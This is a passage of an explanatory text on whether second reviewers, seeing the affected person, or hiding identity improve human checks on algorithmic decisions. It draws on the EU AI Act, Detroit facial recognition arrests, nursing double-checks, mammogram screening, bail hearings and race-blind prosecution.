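An office could keep the better letters and still have caseworkers give their own reasons. The caseworker could first write one or two lines naming the decisive fact, where they found it and any possible innocent explanation for it. The model could then turn those lines into a letter without adding new grounds for the decision. To check whether caseworkers read the drafts, the office could occasionally insert a statement that contradicts the file, count how many caseworkers correct it, and stop those letters before they reach claimants.

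## Does a second reviewer catch more errors?

A two-person rule requires two separate confirmations. How many errors it catches depends on who can stop the decision and on whether the two people make different mistakes. The rule seems safer than relying on one caseworker, because a colleague who opens the claimant's file may notice a problem that is hard to see in a well-written letter. Banks similarly require two signatures on large payments, and nurses check each other's high-risk drugs.

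### How two catch rates combine

Suppose two reviewers each catch 30 percent of the tool's wrong recommendations, and either can block the decision. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 30 percent of the 70 percent that the first misses, which adds 21 percent and brings the total to 51 percent. But if they miss exactly the same errors, they catch only 30 percent together.

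Call one reviewer's catch rate c, and call q the share of that reviewer's missed errors that the other one catches. Then

combined catch rate = c + (1 − c) × q

False overrides add up in the same way. The benefits office has 100 wrong flags and 900 right ones. Suppose each caseworker also overrides 5 percent of the right flags.

| Who reviews | Wrong flags caught (of 100) | Right flags overridden (of 900) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
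|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker | 30 | 45 | 885 |
| Two with unrelated mistakes, either can block | 51 | 88 | 863 |
| Two with unrelated mistakes, both must object | 9 | 2 | 907 |
| Two with identical mistakes | 30 | 45 | 885 |

When either caseworker can block a flag, the second one catches 21 more errors but overrides 43 more correct flags. If the flags determine who loses rent support, and the harms are the same as before, the extra catches prevent $420,000 of harm and the extra false overrides cause $129,000. For the small deductions, the extra catches prevent only $3,150 of harm and the extra false overrides cause $12,900, not including the cost of the second caseworker's time.

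The result reverses if both caseworkers must object. The office makes more correct decisions than with one caseworker, but catches only 9 of the 100 wrong flags. An office can adopt this rule unintentionally by requiring a supervisor to approve every override. Allegheny County has a similar requirement for its tool's most serious cases. In a fraud office, requiring approval for every override would make the tool very hard to overrule.

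The figure of 51 percent is too high even for caseworkers who never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. Say 30 of the 100 wrong flags rest on an obvious mistake, such as a misspelt name, which each caseworker spots 90 percent of the time. The other 70 come from faulty records that look normal, and each caseworker catches only 3 of those. Each still catches 30 errors in total, but together they catch about 36 rather than 51, because most of the errors one misses are also very hard for the other to spot. Reviewers usually need different information as well as separate work to come close to statistical independence.

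### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires two people to check the results of one kind of "high-risk" AI, remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people from features such as the face or voice, without their active involvement, by comparing those features with a database. Under paragraph 5 of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody using such a system may act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Because either person can block the action, the rule should increase the share of errors caught, but it should also mean that more correct matches are not acted on.

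The rule is narrower than it may sound. The European Commission's guidance page *Biometrics* includes software that identifies a suspected burglar from a private security camera, and software that searches a stadium's recordings for offenders after an incident. It excludes systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner. It also excludes a face scanner that looks for banned fans at the stadium gate, because fans have to step in front of it and so take an active part. The rule doesn't entitle a fan whom the scanner wrongly turns away to a second reviewer. It also doesn't cover people whom a tool flags for fraud or ranks low for a job, since those tools don't identify people by their bodies.

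The Act doesn't define "separately verified". *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It adds that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically recording each person's check in the system's logs could be enough. Two people signing a single joint judgment would be hard to reconcile with the word "separately". But neither the article nor the recital requires that the second person not know the first person's answer, or that they look at anything besides the two photographs. Two trained employees who each glance at the same pair of faces and click "confirm" could probably satisfy the requirement.

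The two-person requirement also has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which applies only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. In these settings, a wrong match can lead to arrest or removal from the country. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) lists 16 EU countries whose police already use facial recognition on footage after an incident, and expects four more to follow. In Austria, 581 searches led police to identify 83 suspects. If many countries use the exception, the rule could protect people less reliably from the police than from other users of the technology, such as stadium operators.

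Police would still face other limits. Under the recitals in the Council of the EU's text, searches of recorded footage should be targeted and strictly necessary, and Article 26 of the Act forbids police from making decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of such a search. These limits don't require a second person, but one competent officer who finds other evidence may protect a suspect better than two who compare faces.

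The two-person rule was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The amendment did not change the rule's wording.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. The grace period covers a system's type and model, not just individual units, so a private stadium could install a new copy of an old model in 2029 and never have to consult a second person, as long as nobody had changed the design significantly.

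### Two looks at the same photograph

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over a 2018 theft of watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. The Michigan State Police had run a blurry still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which matched it to Williams's expired driving licence. Detroit police then showed six photographs, including his, to a security contractor. She picked Williams, although she had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the video.

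The contractor compared the same blurry face with another photograph of the man the software had already selected, so her choice only looked like confirmation from a second source. Facial recognition searches a database for the faces most similar to the one in the picture, so when it is wrong, it tends to pick an innocent person who looks like the culprit. A reviewer who then judges by resemblance is likely to repeat the mistake, and a larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike.

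An actual witness can make the same error. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a robbery and carjacking. Facial recognition software had suggested her, and the victim then picked her old photograph from a set of six. The victim had seen the robber, but Woodruff was in the set because the software had found that she looked like the suspect. Prosecutors later dropped the case. By January 2025 The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial recognition matches.

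More training might help the second reviewer. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to search for a target among similar faces proposed by a passport office's software. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. The Act's requirement for competence and training could therefore matter more than its requirement for a second person, provided regulators don't treat daily use of the software as training.

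A question unrelated to the photograph would be even better. The New York Times reported in 2020 that Williams was driving home from work at the time of the theft and had posted a video from his car. An officer might have cleared him by asking where he was that afternoon.

The June 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit takes this approach. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. If the software suggests someone, police need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime before putting them in a line-up. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, the city also paid him $300,000 and agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit cases back to 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce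 the agreement for four years.

Detroit's rule requires a second kind of evidence, while the EU's requires a second person. Detroit's would have helped Williams more, since several people had already handled his match. Officers would still have to judge what counts as independent evidence. A phone record that places the suspect near the shop would be good evidence, but a description such as "large man in a baseball cap" would add almost nothing, because the software had already chosen someone who looked like that.

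### Groups that decide together

Two reviewers might help each other by talking. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023) with 326 people recruited online, who read profiles of real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts have used. In the main part of the experiment, 93 people worked alone on six cases, and the others formed 92 groups of two or three, which had to agree on an answer in a chatroom. Each correct answer earned a bonus.

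| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Overrode COMPAS when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups' catch rate was therefore 32 percent, compared with 47 percent for people working alone, but the groups also made fewer false overrides. Their predictions were about as accurate as those of people working alone, and the small difference could be chance, though the groups used two or three times as many people.

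If three people each had a 47 percent chance of catching an error, and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would catch about 46 percent of errors. If any one of them could block the prediction, they would catch 85 percent. The groups, which discussed their decisions, caught far fewer than either rule would have. Talking seems to have moved people towards the tool more than combining their separate opinions would have.

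In the chat logs, some groups opened the discussion with COMPAS's answer, and some members cited it to win an argument. When members could not agree, they sometimes used it as a tiebreaker. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". The requirement to reach consensus probably encouraged this, because siding with COMPAS ended the discussion without any member having to give in to another.

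The groups had some advantages. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, while the gap for groups was only 1.8 points. Other measures of fairness showed no clear difference between individuals and groups. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected the tool's advice, which might help a junior caseworker stand by an override. Groups whose members had different ways of judging cases relied on the tool less, but were no more accurate. Chiang and colleagues also found that group members gave themselves less credit for correct decisions and gave the tool more, but did not assign blame for wrong decisions differently.

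The participants were members of the public who had eight facts about each defendant, and COMPAS was right about only 57 percent of the profiles. Professionals with a full file might learn more from each other. The chatroom also did not test a two-person rule, because nobody had to reach a conclusion alone. The experiment is best read as a warning against showing two reviewers the same recommendation and telling them to agree.

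An older experiment suggests that this problem also occurs outside chatrooms. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with individuals on a simulated flight task. When the automated aid failed to report a problem, or gave an instruction that other instruments contradicted, the crews were as likely to make errors as the individuals.

### Double-checking medicines

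Hospitals have used second checks that do not involve AI for decades. Many require two nurses to check certain drugs before one of them gives the dose. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of the practice. Only three were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no difference, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None looked at whether patients came to less harm.

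The most informative study is *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021). Westbrook and colleagues sent observers to follow 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The observers recorded whether the second nurse checked independently or was "primed", meaning the first nurse had shared information that could influence the check. For example, a nurse who says "this is 5 millilitres, can you check it?" primes a colleague to see that amount.

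Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5 percent of these and an independent one for just 1 percent. The remaining 6.5 percent got an incomplete check or none. Errors were about as common with a double check as without one. The study therefore provides little evidence about independent checks, but it does show that nurses on a busy ward can end up doing mostly primed checks under a rule that requires independent ones. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours of work for every 1,000 doses.

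When policy did not require a second check, nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of the doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they asked for themselves. But nobody assigned these checks at random, so the nurses who asked for them may just have been more careful.

A simulation better shows what a second check can do when people actually perform it. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), Douglass and colleagues planted two errors in an emergency scenario. Every pair of nurses who double-checked noticed that the vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 54 percent of nurses who checked alone. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 33 percent of pairs and 9 percent of single nurses noticed, a difference that could be due to chance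 in a trial with only 43 pairs. Nurses could catch the wrong drug by reading the label, but they had to redo the calculation to catch the wrong dose, and most pairs missed it.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

Some of the best evidence for a second reader comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Taylor and Potts (2008) pooled 17 comparisons of double and single reading in *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography*. Double reading found more cancers but also called back more women for further tests, as expected when either reader alone can call a woman back. Where a further reader or a discussion settled disagreements, double reading found more cancers and called back fewer women than single reading did.

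The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard double reading to test whether every scan needs two radiologists. AI software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and on the riskier scans the software also marked suspicious areas.

The trial's earlier results left open whether the additional cancers found in the AI-supported group would ever have caused harm, since screening can find tumours that never do. Gommers and colleagues reported on the next two years in The Lancet in January 2026. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment, and which are often dangerous.

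| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did. For most scans, then, one radiologist with this software did at least as well as two without it.

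The trial doesn't show that a second reader is useless. It changed both the number of radiologists and the help they had, so we can't tell how well two radiologists with AI would have done if they had read every scan. It also used only one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists in one country. The software itself acted as a kind of extra reader, and probably a useful one, because its mistakes differ somewhat from a person's.

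The arrangement may not transfer easily to a fraud office. The screening software's developers could train it on scans from women whose later health was known, so its scores reliably separated risky scans from safe ones. To reserve its second caseworker for risky cases, a fraud office needs equally reliable scores, and the confidence scores a tool gives its flags are often a poor substitute. The caseworkers are also there to check the tool's flags. If the same tool selects which flags get a second review, its weaknesses affect both the flags and the selection.

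### Making the second review count

A second reviewer adds nothing if the first expects a colleague to catch any mistake and the second assumes a colleague has already looked. Giving them different tasks makes it harder for either to leave the work to the other. For example, one caseworker could check the earnings record with the employer while the other phones the claimant, and each would write down what they found. Testing them separately on closed cases would also prevent either from relying on the other's results.

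If the problem is that the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's answer, the software can hide it until both have decided. The nurses' primed checks show why a written policy is not enough, since two people standing over the same tray on a ward will talk. An office that sends files electronically can keep the first decision off the second caseworker's screen. It should also hide who went first, because a junior caseworker may otherwise defer to a supervisor's known habits.

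Hiding a colleague's answer from a second reviewer does not help if both people defer to the same tool. One of them has to work without its output, or with evidence that the tool never used. Research on facial recognition is somewhat encouraging. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) combined separate judgments about whether two photographs showed the same person. Combining one examiner's judgment with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgments. The examiners hadn't seen the algorithm's answers, whereas a police officer who checks a face that the software has picked already knows its answer.

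A caseworker who doesn't see the tool's flags will often disagree with it, and will often be wrong, so the office needs a way to settle disagreements other than deferring to the tool. Suppose one caseworker sees the flags and, as before, overrides 30 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones. A colleague who sees only the files would override 60 of the wrong flags and 180 of the right ones, as in the earlier example of caseworkers working alone. If their mistakes are unrelated and either can override a flag, together they override 72 wrong flags and 216 right ones, which is worthwhile only for the most serious decisions.

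If an experienced third person settles the roughly 261 cases where the two disagree, and gets 80 percent of them right, the office catches about 61 wrong flags and overrides about 50 right ones. It catches twice as many errors as one caseworker would, with hardly any more false overrides. It makes 911 correct decisions, slightly more than the 900 it would make by following the tool every time.

The gain depends on the third person being right 80 percent of the time, which is an invented figure. At 60 percent, the office would catch about 50 wrong flags and override about 92 right ones, which is no better than adding a second caseworker who sees the flags and can block them. The arrangement also requires another 1,000 reviews a month without the tool's help, plus 261 harder ones. Few offices could spare the staff to do this for small deductions, but it might be worth doing to prevent mistaken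 evictions.

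## Does seeing the person affected make decisions better?

Showing reviewers a photograph of the claimant beside a fraud flag costs almost nothing compared with hiring a second caseworker. People who worry about moral distance hope that a face, a name or a personal story would make reviewers take more care. Others want offices to hide such details because they can trigger prejudice. It is less certain than it sounds that knowing who someone is changes how people treat them, though both sides assume it does.

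### One child or many

The economist Thomas Schelling described the identifiable-victim effect in a 1968 essay on the value of saving lives. He wrote that people will send in coins if a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. But few will shed a tear or give money if they hear that hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax and slightly more patients will die as a result.

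Schelling's girl is also a child with an urgent need, so people might help her for reasons other than being able to picture her. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to isolate the effect of identification. In a laboratory game, participants who had kept their money could give some to others who had lost theirs. They gave more when the recipient's number had already been drawn than when the draw was still to come. In a second experiment, people gave more towards a house for a poor family if the charity's letter said the family "has been selected" than if it said "will be selected", though neither letter gave any details about the family.

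*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiments. In the first, 121 people at an American university earned five dollars for filling in a survey, then read a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, and others showed a photograph of one girl with a short description. Before reading the letter, half the participants read a brief lesson explaining that people usually react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics.

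| Average donation | Statistics about hunger | One girl |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson about the effect | $1.26 | $1.36 |

The lesson halved donations to the girl without significantly raising donations to the others. Small and colleagues think this is because sympathy comes quickly, and analysis suppresses it but can't create it for people who evoked little to begin with. If they are right and an office added both a photograph and a pause, the pause might cancel the photograph's effect.

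### Failed replications

Later research suggests there may be little effect to suppress. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification explains about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in how much people help. The effect was reliable mainly in particular circumstances, such as when the victim was a photographed child who lived in poverty and bore little responsibility for needing help. Those circumstances are very different from a decision about an adult whom a tool has flagged for fraud.

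Even 0.05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies, adjusting for this bias, and estimated 0.002. They also repeated two of the Save the Children experiments. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* page, part of a public database of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations, with a plausible upper limit of 0.3 percent.

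Participants in this replication only imagined donating, whereas the original participants gave away real money. But that difference can't explain another failed replication. In 2005, the psychologists Kogut and Ritov asked 120 people how much they would hypothetically give to save one sick child or a group of eight, with or without identifying details. A replication with 1,835 Americans, who also imagined donating, found no effect of identification, group size or the two together.

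A designer can't assume that adding a face to a screen will make people care more, even in charity appeals, the setting for most of the research. A particular photograph may still move some people to give.

### When the person may have done something wrong

In courts and fraud offices, identifying the accused might make reviewers harsher towards them. Small and Loewenstein, in *The Devil You Know* (2005), tested this with a game in which players could share money with their group or keep it. Those who had shared could then pay to reduce the earnings of those who hadn't. They punished more when they knew which player they were punishing, even though this told them nothing meaningful about that person. They were also angrier, which suggests that identification strengthens whatever people already feel.

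By contrast, Blanke and Twardawski, in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, review several experiments in which people treated identified offenders more leniently, including for minor offences such as littering. In experiments on sexual harassment by Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir, with nearly 4,000 participants in all, people considered an accused person more credible and less blameworthy if they knew the person's first name. Alleged victims gained no similar advantage from being named. A company that showed investigators the names of both parties could therefore bias its decisions in favour of the accused.

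Blanke and Twardawski suggest that the results differ because of who does the punishing. In the money game, the punishers were themselves the victims, and a victim who can identify the offender has a clearer target for their anger. Someone unaffected by the offence may become more curious about why the offender did it. The researchers planned an experiment to compare these situations directly.

More recent work complicates their explanation. Seubert's *Of facts and faces* reports three experiments in which 324 people who were not victims could spend money to punish an offender or compensate a victim. According to the project's 2026 conference poster, they punished more when they could see the offender and compensated more when they could see the victim. Written information about the people had no such influence. This may be because a face draws attention to that person's part in the story,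 whatever feelings that evokes.

A judge or caseworker is usually an outsider to the case, so Blanke and Twardawski's account predicts more leniency when they can see the person. But a caseworker who thinks of fraud as stealing from the service might feel more like a victim, and could become harsher. An office can't safely guess which will happen.

### From donations to decisions

There is no correct amount to give a hungry child, so a donor can't really make a mistake. But a caseworker can make the wrong decision, so it matters which of the tool's flags a photograph leads them to override.

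Suppose again that caseworkers override 30 of the 100 wrong flags and 45 of the 900 right ones, and uphold the other 70 wrong flags and 855 right ones. The office then adds photographs, and out of sympathy the caseworkers override a tenth of the flags they would have upheld. A claimant who committed fraud can look just as sympathetic as one who didn't, so they override a tenth of each group. They correct 7 more errors and make 86 new ones. If rent support is at stake, with the same harms as before, the photographs prevent $140,000 of harm and cause $258,000. For the photographs to break even, wrongly ending someone's support would have to do about 12 times as much harm as wrongly continuing it.

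A personal statement could do much better because, like an employer's letter and unlike an honest-sounding voice, it can give the caseworker facts to check. A claimant might write, for example, that the undeclared earnings belong to a brother with the same initials. If such statements lead caseworkers to override 14 of the 70 remaining wrong flags and 9 of the 855 right ones, they prevent $280,000 of harm and cause $27,000, whether or not the caseworkers know the claimants' names.

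Seeing a face might also help indirectly, by prompting a tired caseworker to open a file they would otherwise have skipped. That would raise the catch rate without relying on sympathy to choose between cases. The most famous study of photographs in professional work seemed to show something like this.

### Patient photographs

Yehonatan Turner and Irith Hadas-Halpern, radiologists in Jerusalem, presented a study at a conference in 2008. They photographed 318 patients who had come for CT scans, and each patient's photograph appeared automatically when a radiologist opened the scan. The 15 radiologists said the photographs made them feel more empathy. Three months later, the researchers took 81 scans on which the radiologists had reported incidental findings (abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan) and showed them to the radiologists again without the photographs. This time, the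 radiologists left about 80 percent of those findings unreported.

The study's design could have produced this result even if the photographs had no effect. Radiologists don't report every minor abnormality they see. Suppose they report a given one a fifth of the time, roughly at random, with or without a photograph. If researchers select only scans where a radiologist reported one and have them read again, about four-fifths of those findings will be missing from the second reading. To rule this out, the study needed a group that read the scans a second time with the photographs still there. It also needed scans with no findings in the first reading.

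Later research tested whether photographs help radiologists catch mix-ups between patients. Tridandapani and colleagues (2013) photographed patients as they were X-rayed, then deliberately mismatched some of the files, pairing a new X-ray with an older one from a different patient. Radiologists noticed far more of these mix-ups when they could see the photographs. They could detect an error by seeing that the two photographs showed different people, which doesn't require empathy.

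A fraud tool can also mix up two people's records, but a photograph would rarely help a caseworker notice, because earnings records don't usually come with one. A date of birth or an old address beside each record would help instead.

### Bail hearings by video

Bail hearings provide evidence about what happens when officials no longer see the person face to face. In 1999, Cook County, which includes Chicago, began holding most bail hearings for serious crimes over closed-circuit television. Hearings for homicide and some sexual offences stayed in person. *Efficiency and Cost* (Diamond, Bowman and colleagues, 2010) used these as a comparison group, with records from about eight years before the change to about eight years after. Average bail rose by 51 percent for the offences that moved to video, with no comparable rise for those that stayed in person.

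The comparison makes it unlikely that judges had become stricter with everyone. This is much better evidence than a charity experiment, since the judges were professionals and their decisions sent people to jail. But video changed more than the defendant's physical presence. The picture was poor, and defendants were in a different room from their lawyer as well as the judge, so they couldn't whisper a correction if the prosecutor got their job or record wrong. Bail may therefore have risen because judges had less sympathy, had fewer facts, or found defendants more suspicious on a bad screen.

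The study also doesn't show which bail amounts were right, since higher bail might have prevented some missed court dates and new crimes. After a lawsuit, the county went back to in-person hearings. That was probably the right decision, because video saved little on hearings that often took less than a minute, and defendants had a lot to lose.

Chicago's experience is a reasonable argument against a process in which nobody meets the defendant. It is weaker evidence about adding a photograph to a form, because a photograph doesn't give the defendant a chance to correct errors on the form.

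### What judges see in a face

If judges are more lenient with people they can see, they may not be equally lenient with all of them. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained an algorithm to predict which defendants judges in a North Carolina county would jail. Using only the mug shot, the algorithm could account for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. The judges were supposed to decide based on risk, but they had apparently been responding to something in the defendants' appearance.

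The researchers had the algorithm generate pairs of similar faces, one of which it predicted judges would jail more often, and asked people to describe the difference. From these descriptions, they found that judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed and those with fuller, heavier faces. Race and other demographic facts did not fully explain either pattern, and neither did features that psychologists had already studied, such as how trustworthy a face looks.

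The defendants' appearance wasn't randomised, so the judges may have been responding to something associated with it. A dishevelled defendant, for example, may be homeless or unwell, and either could make it harder to return to court. It is more difficult to think of a good reason for releasing people with heavier faces. A judge who relies on appearance without realising it can't explain it in response to a justification prompt, and a defence lawyer can't argue against it.

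These results are compatible with Chicago's. Judges could set lower bail on average when they see defendants in person, but give most of the reduction to defendants whose faces they respond to favorably. An office that measured only average bail would miss how unfairly the leniency was distributed.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to grant or refuse parole to fictional candidates, each shown with a photograph. Participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. About 60 percent of their judgments were accurate in each condition. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates fell from 27 percentage points when they decided alone to 17 with the recommendation and 11 with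 the chart added.

Most or all of that fall could be due to the growing number of cases. Someone who treats both groups identically will still do better with one of them by chance, and the gap tends to be larger when there are fewer cases. At 60 percent accuracy, chance alone would produce average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the different numbers of cases would not distort their results, but the pattern they found is very close to these figures.

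Every candidate in the experiment had a photograph, so the experiment can't show what effect the photographs had. A direct test would give reviewers the same cases and the same AI advice, and randomly vary whether they also saw a photograph, a name or a personal account. Researchers would need to report the catch rate and the false override rate separately for different groups of people, because a photograph that helped white claimants and hurt Black ones might leave both overall rates unchanged.

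### The case for hiding identity

If reviewers learn little about a case from a person's face but can still be swayed by it, the obvious precaution is to hide the face and anything else that reveals race. Prosecutors are good candidates for this because they often use a police report to decide whether to charge a suspect they haven't met, and they seldom have to explain a decision to charge.

*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes software that automatically removes clues to race from police reports. It replaces names, places, physical descriptions and direct mentions of race with neutral labels, so that the story still makes sense. A large American prosecutor's office used it for incoming felony cases. People who read the edited reports found it difficult to guess the suspect's race.

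The software did not substantially change how often prosecutors charged people. The researchers had expected this, because they had found little sign that the office treated suspects of different races differently to begin with. The trial shows that an office can hide race without losing the information it needs, but not how much hiding race would help in an office that does discriminate.

California has nevertheless made the method compulsory. Since January 2025, section 741 of its Penal Code has required prosecutors to carry out a race-blind first evaluation of many cases, then review the unedited file before making the final decision. If the second review changes an initial decision to charge or not to charge, they must record why. The law lets offices exclude certain kinds of case, including homicides, hate crimes and domestic violence, in which identities or relationships may be part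 of the evidence.

Unlike asking people to be fair, hiding identity doesn't depend on reviewers noticing their own prejudice or having the willpower to resist it on a busy day. It can also protect people with whom reviewers would sympathize less. In an experiment with white mock jurors, photographs of a murdered woman's body led to more guilty verdicts when she was white or Latina but not when she was Black. Showing reviewers vivid material to make them care may mostly increase their concern for people they already find easy to care about.

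But a blind reviewer can't correct unfairness that is already in the file. If police search Black drivers more often, they will find more drugs on them, and the edited report will describe the drugs accurately. The prosecutor won't see that the search resembles many others. A decision aid trained on those arrests has the same problem, whether or not its input includes the suspect's race.

Blinding can also stop people from making fair allowances. In France, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) studied companies that let the public employment service remove names and other personal details from some applicants' CVs. Candidates from immigrant backgrounds or poor neighbourhoods were less likely to get an interview when their CVs were anonymous. One explanation is that recruiters made allowances for gaps in work history when they knew a candidate's background, and couldn't when they didn't.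 The companies had volunteered for the study, so they may have been unusually well disposed towards minority candidates. Anonymous CVs might have the opposite effect where recruiters are prejudiced.

### Do identified people have a stronger claim?

Some philosophers think it can be justified to favour the person one can see, at least when lives are at stake, although doing so has looked like an error so far. Their disagreement is relevant to how an office should divide its time between the claimant at the counter and the hundreds in the queue.

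Suppose the benefits office has one spare week of a caseworker's time. It could spend the week on Maria, who is certain to be wrongly evicted unless someone corrects her records. Or it could correct part of the database, which would prevent one wrongful eviction among next month's 1,000 flagged claimants, though nobody can say whose. Either choice saves one home. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, sees no reason to prefer Maria, and would correct the database if that saved two homes.

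Johann Frick defends a form of contractualism, the view that an action is right if it can be justified to each person it affects. He compares the complaints people could make before anyone knows the outcome. If the office corrects the database, Maria can complain that it left her to certain eviction. If it helps Maria, each of the other claimants can complain only of an extra one-in-a-thousand risk. Maria's complaint is much stronger, which counts in favour of helping her even if the other choice would save more homes.

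A standard objection uses vaccines. Imagine a million children who will die of a disease unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other has a 99.9 percent chance of curing each child completely, so about 1,000 will die. On Frick's view, doctors should use the second vaccine, because any child would reasonably accept a tiny risk of death to avoid certain paralysis. But if a cheap genetic test could identify the children the second vaccine would fail, those children could object to certain death, and doctors should use the first. The second vaccine would fail just as many children with or without the test, so many people find it arbitrary that what doctors owe the children depends on how easy the test is. In an office, a rule like this might discourage managers from finding out whom their tool harms.

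Norman Daniels gives a different reason for helping the identified person, that it is unfair for one person to carry a concentrated risk when others each carry only a small share. Maria faces certain eviction, so she is worse off than anyone in the queue. But the same argument can support abandoning the identified person. In one example, five people will all die without help, and a rescuer can save either Anthony or one of the other four, chosen at random. If chances of survival should be shared fairly, the rescuer should give the four a 25 percent chance each instead of saving Anthony for certain.

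Even if Frick or Daniels is right, neither gives any weight to a photograph. Maria's claim comes from the certainty of her loss and would be just as strong if the office knew her only as claimant 417. If claimant 418 faces the same loss and differs only in having no picture in the file, neither theory supports helping Maria first.

Sympathy for one person can easily lead people to act in ways these theories don't support. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants heard an interview with a seriously ill girl named Sheri. They could move her up a charity's waiting list, ahead of children who had greater need or had waited longer. Among participants asked to imagine how she felt, 73 percent moved her up, compared with 33 percent of those asked to stay objective. Moving her up made other children on the list, who gave no interviews, wait longer.

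An agency can make a similar mistake on a larger scale. If a newspaper prints a photograph of one wrongly evicted claimant, officials may quickly give that person their home back but leave the faulty database as it is. Some research on public attitudes has found that stories about individuals can reduce support for policies to help people in need, compared with stories about the overall problem. A fair response would be to fix the claimant's case and then search for everyone else whose records contain the same fault.

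### Facts first, identity later

An office can reveal personal information in stages. Forensic scientists have developed a method called sequential unmasking, in which an examiner judges the relevant evidence before seeing information that might bias the judgment. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025), in *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases*, explain the method and propose using it when psychologists and psychiatrists assess defendants.

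The method comes partly from the work of the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror. He found that fingerprint experts were more likely to match a suspect's prints to those from a crime scene if they knew that a witness had placed the suspect there. The witness might have been right, but the statement contains no information about the ridges on a finger. If the examiner lets it influence the comparison, a court will count the same statement twice, once as testimony and once as part of the fingerprint evidence.

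Under sequential unmasking, the office first removes information irrelevant to the task. It then gives the examiner the rest in order, starting with what is most objective and relevant. A psychologist assessing whether a defendant is fit for trial would look at the records and the defendant's behaviour and form hypotheses before reading earlier evaluators' conclusions. Otherwise, one doctor's mistaken diagnosis can pass from report to report, with each new evaluator finding signs of it because they expect to.

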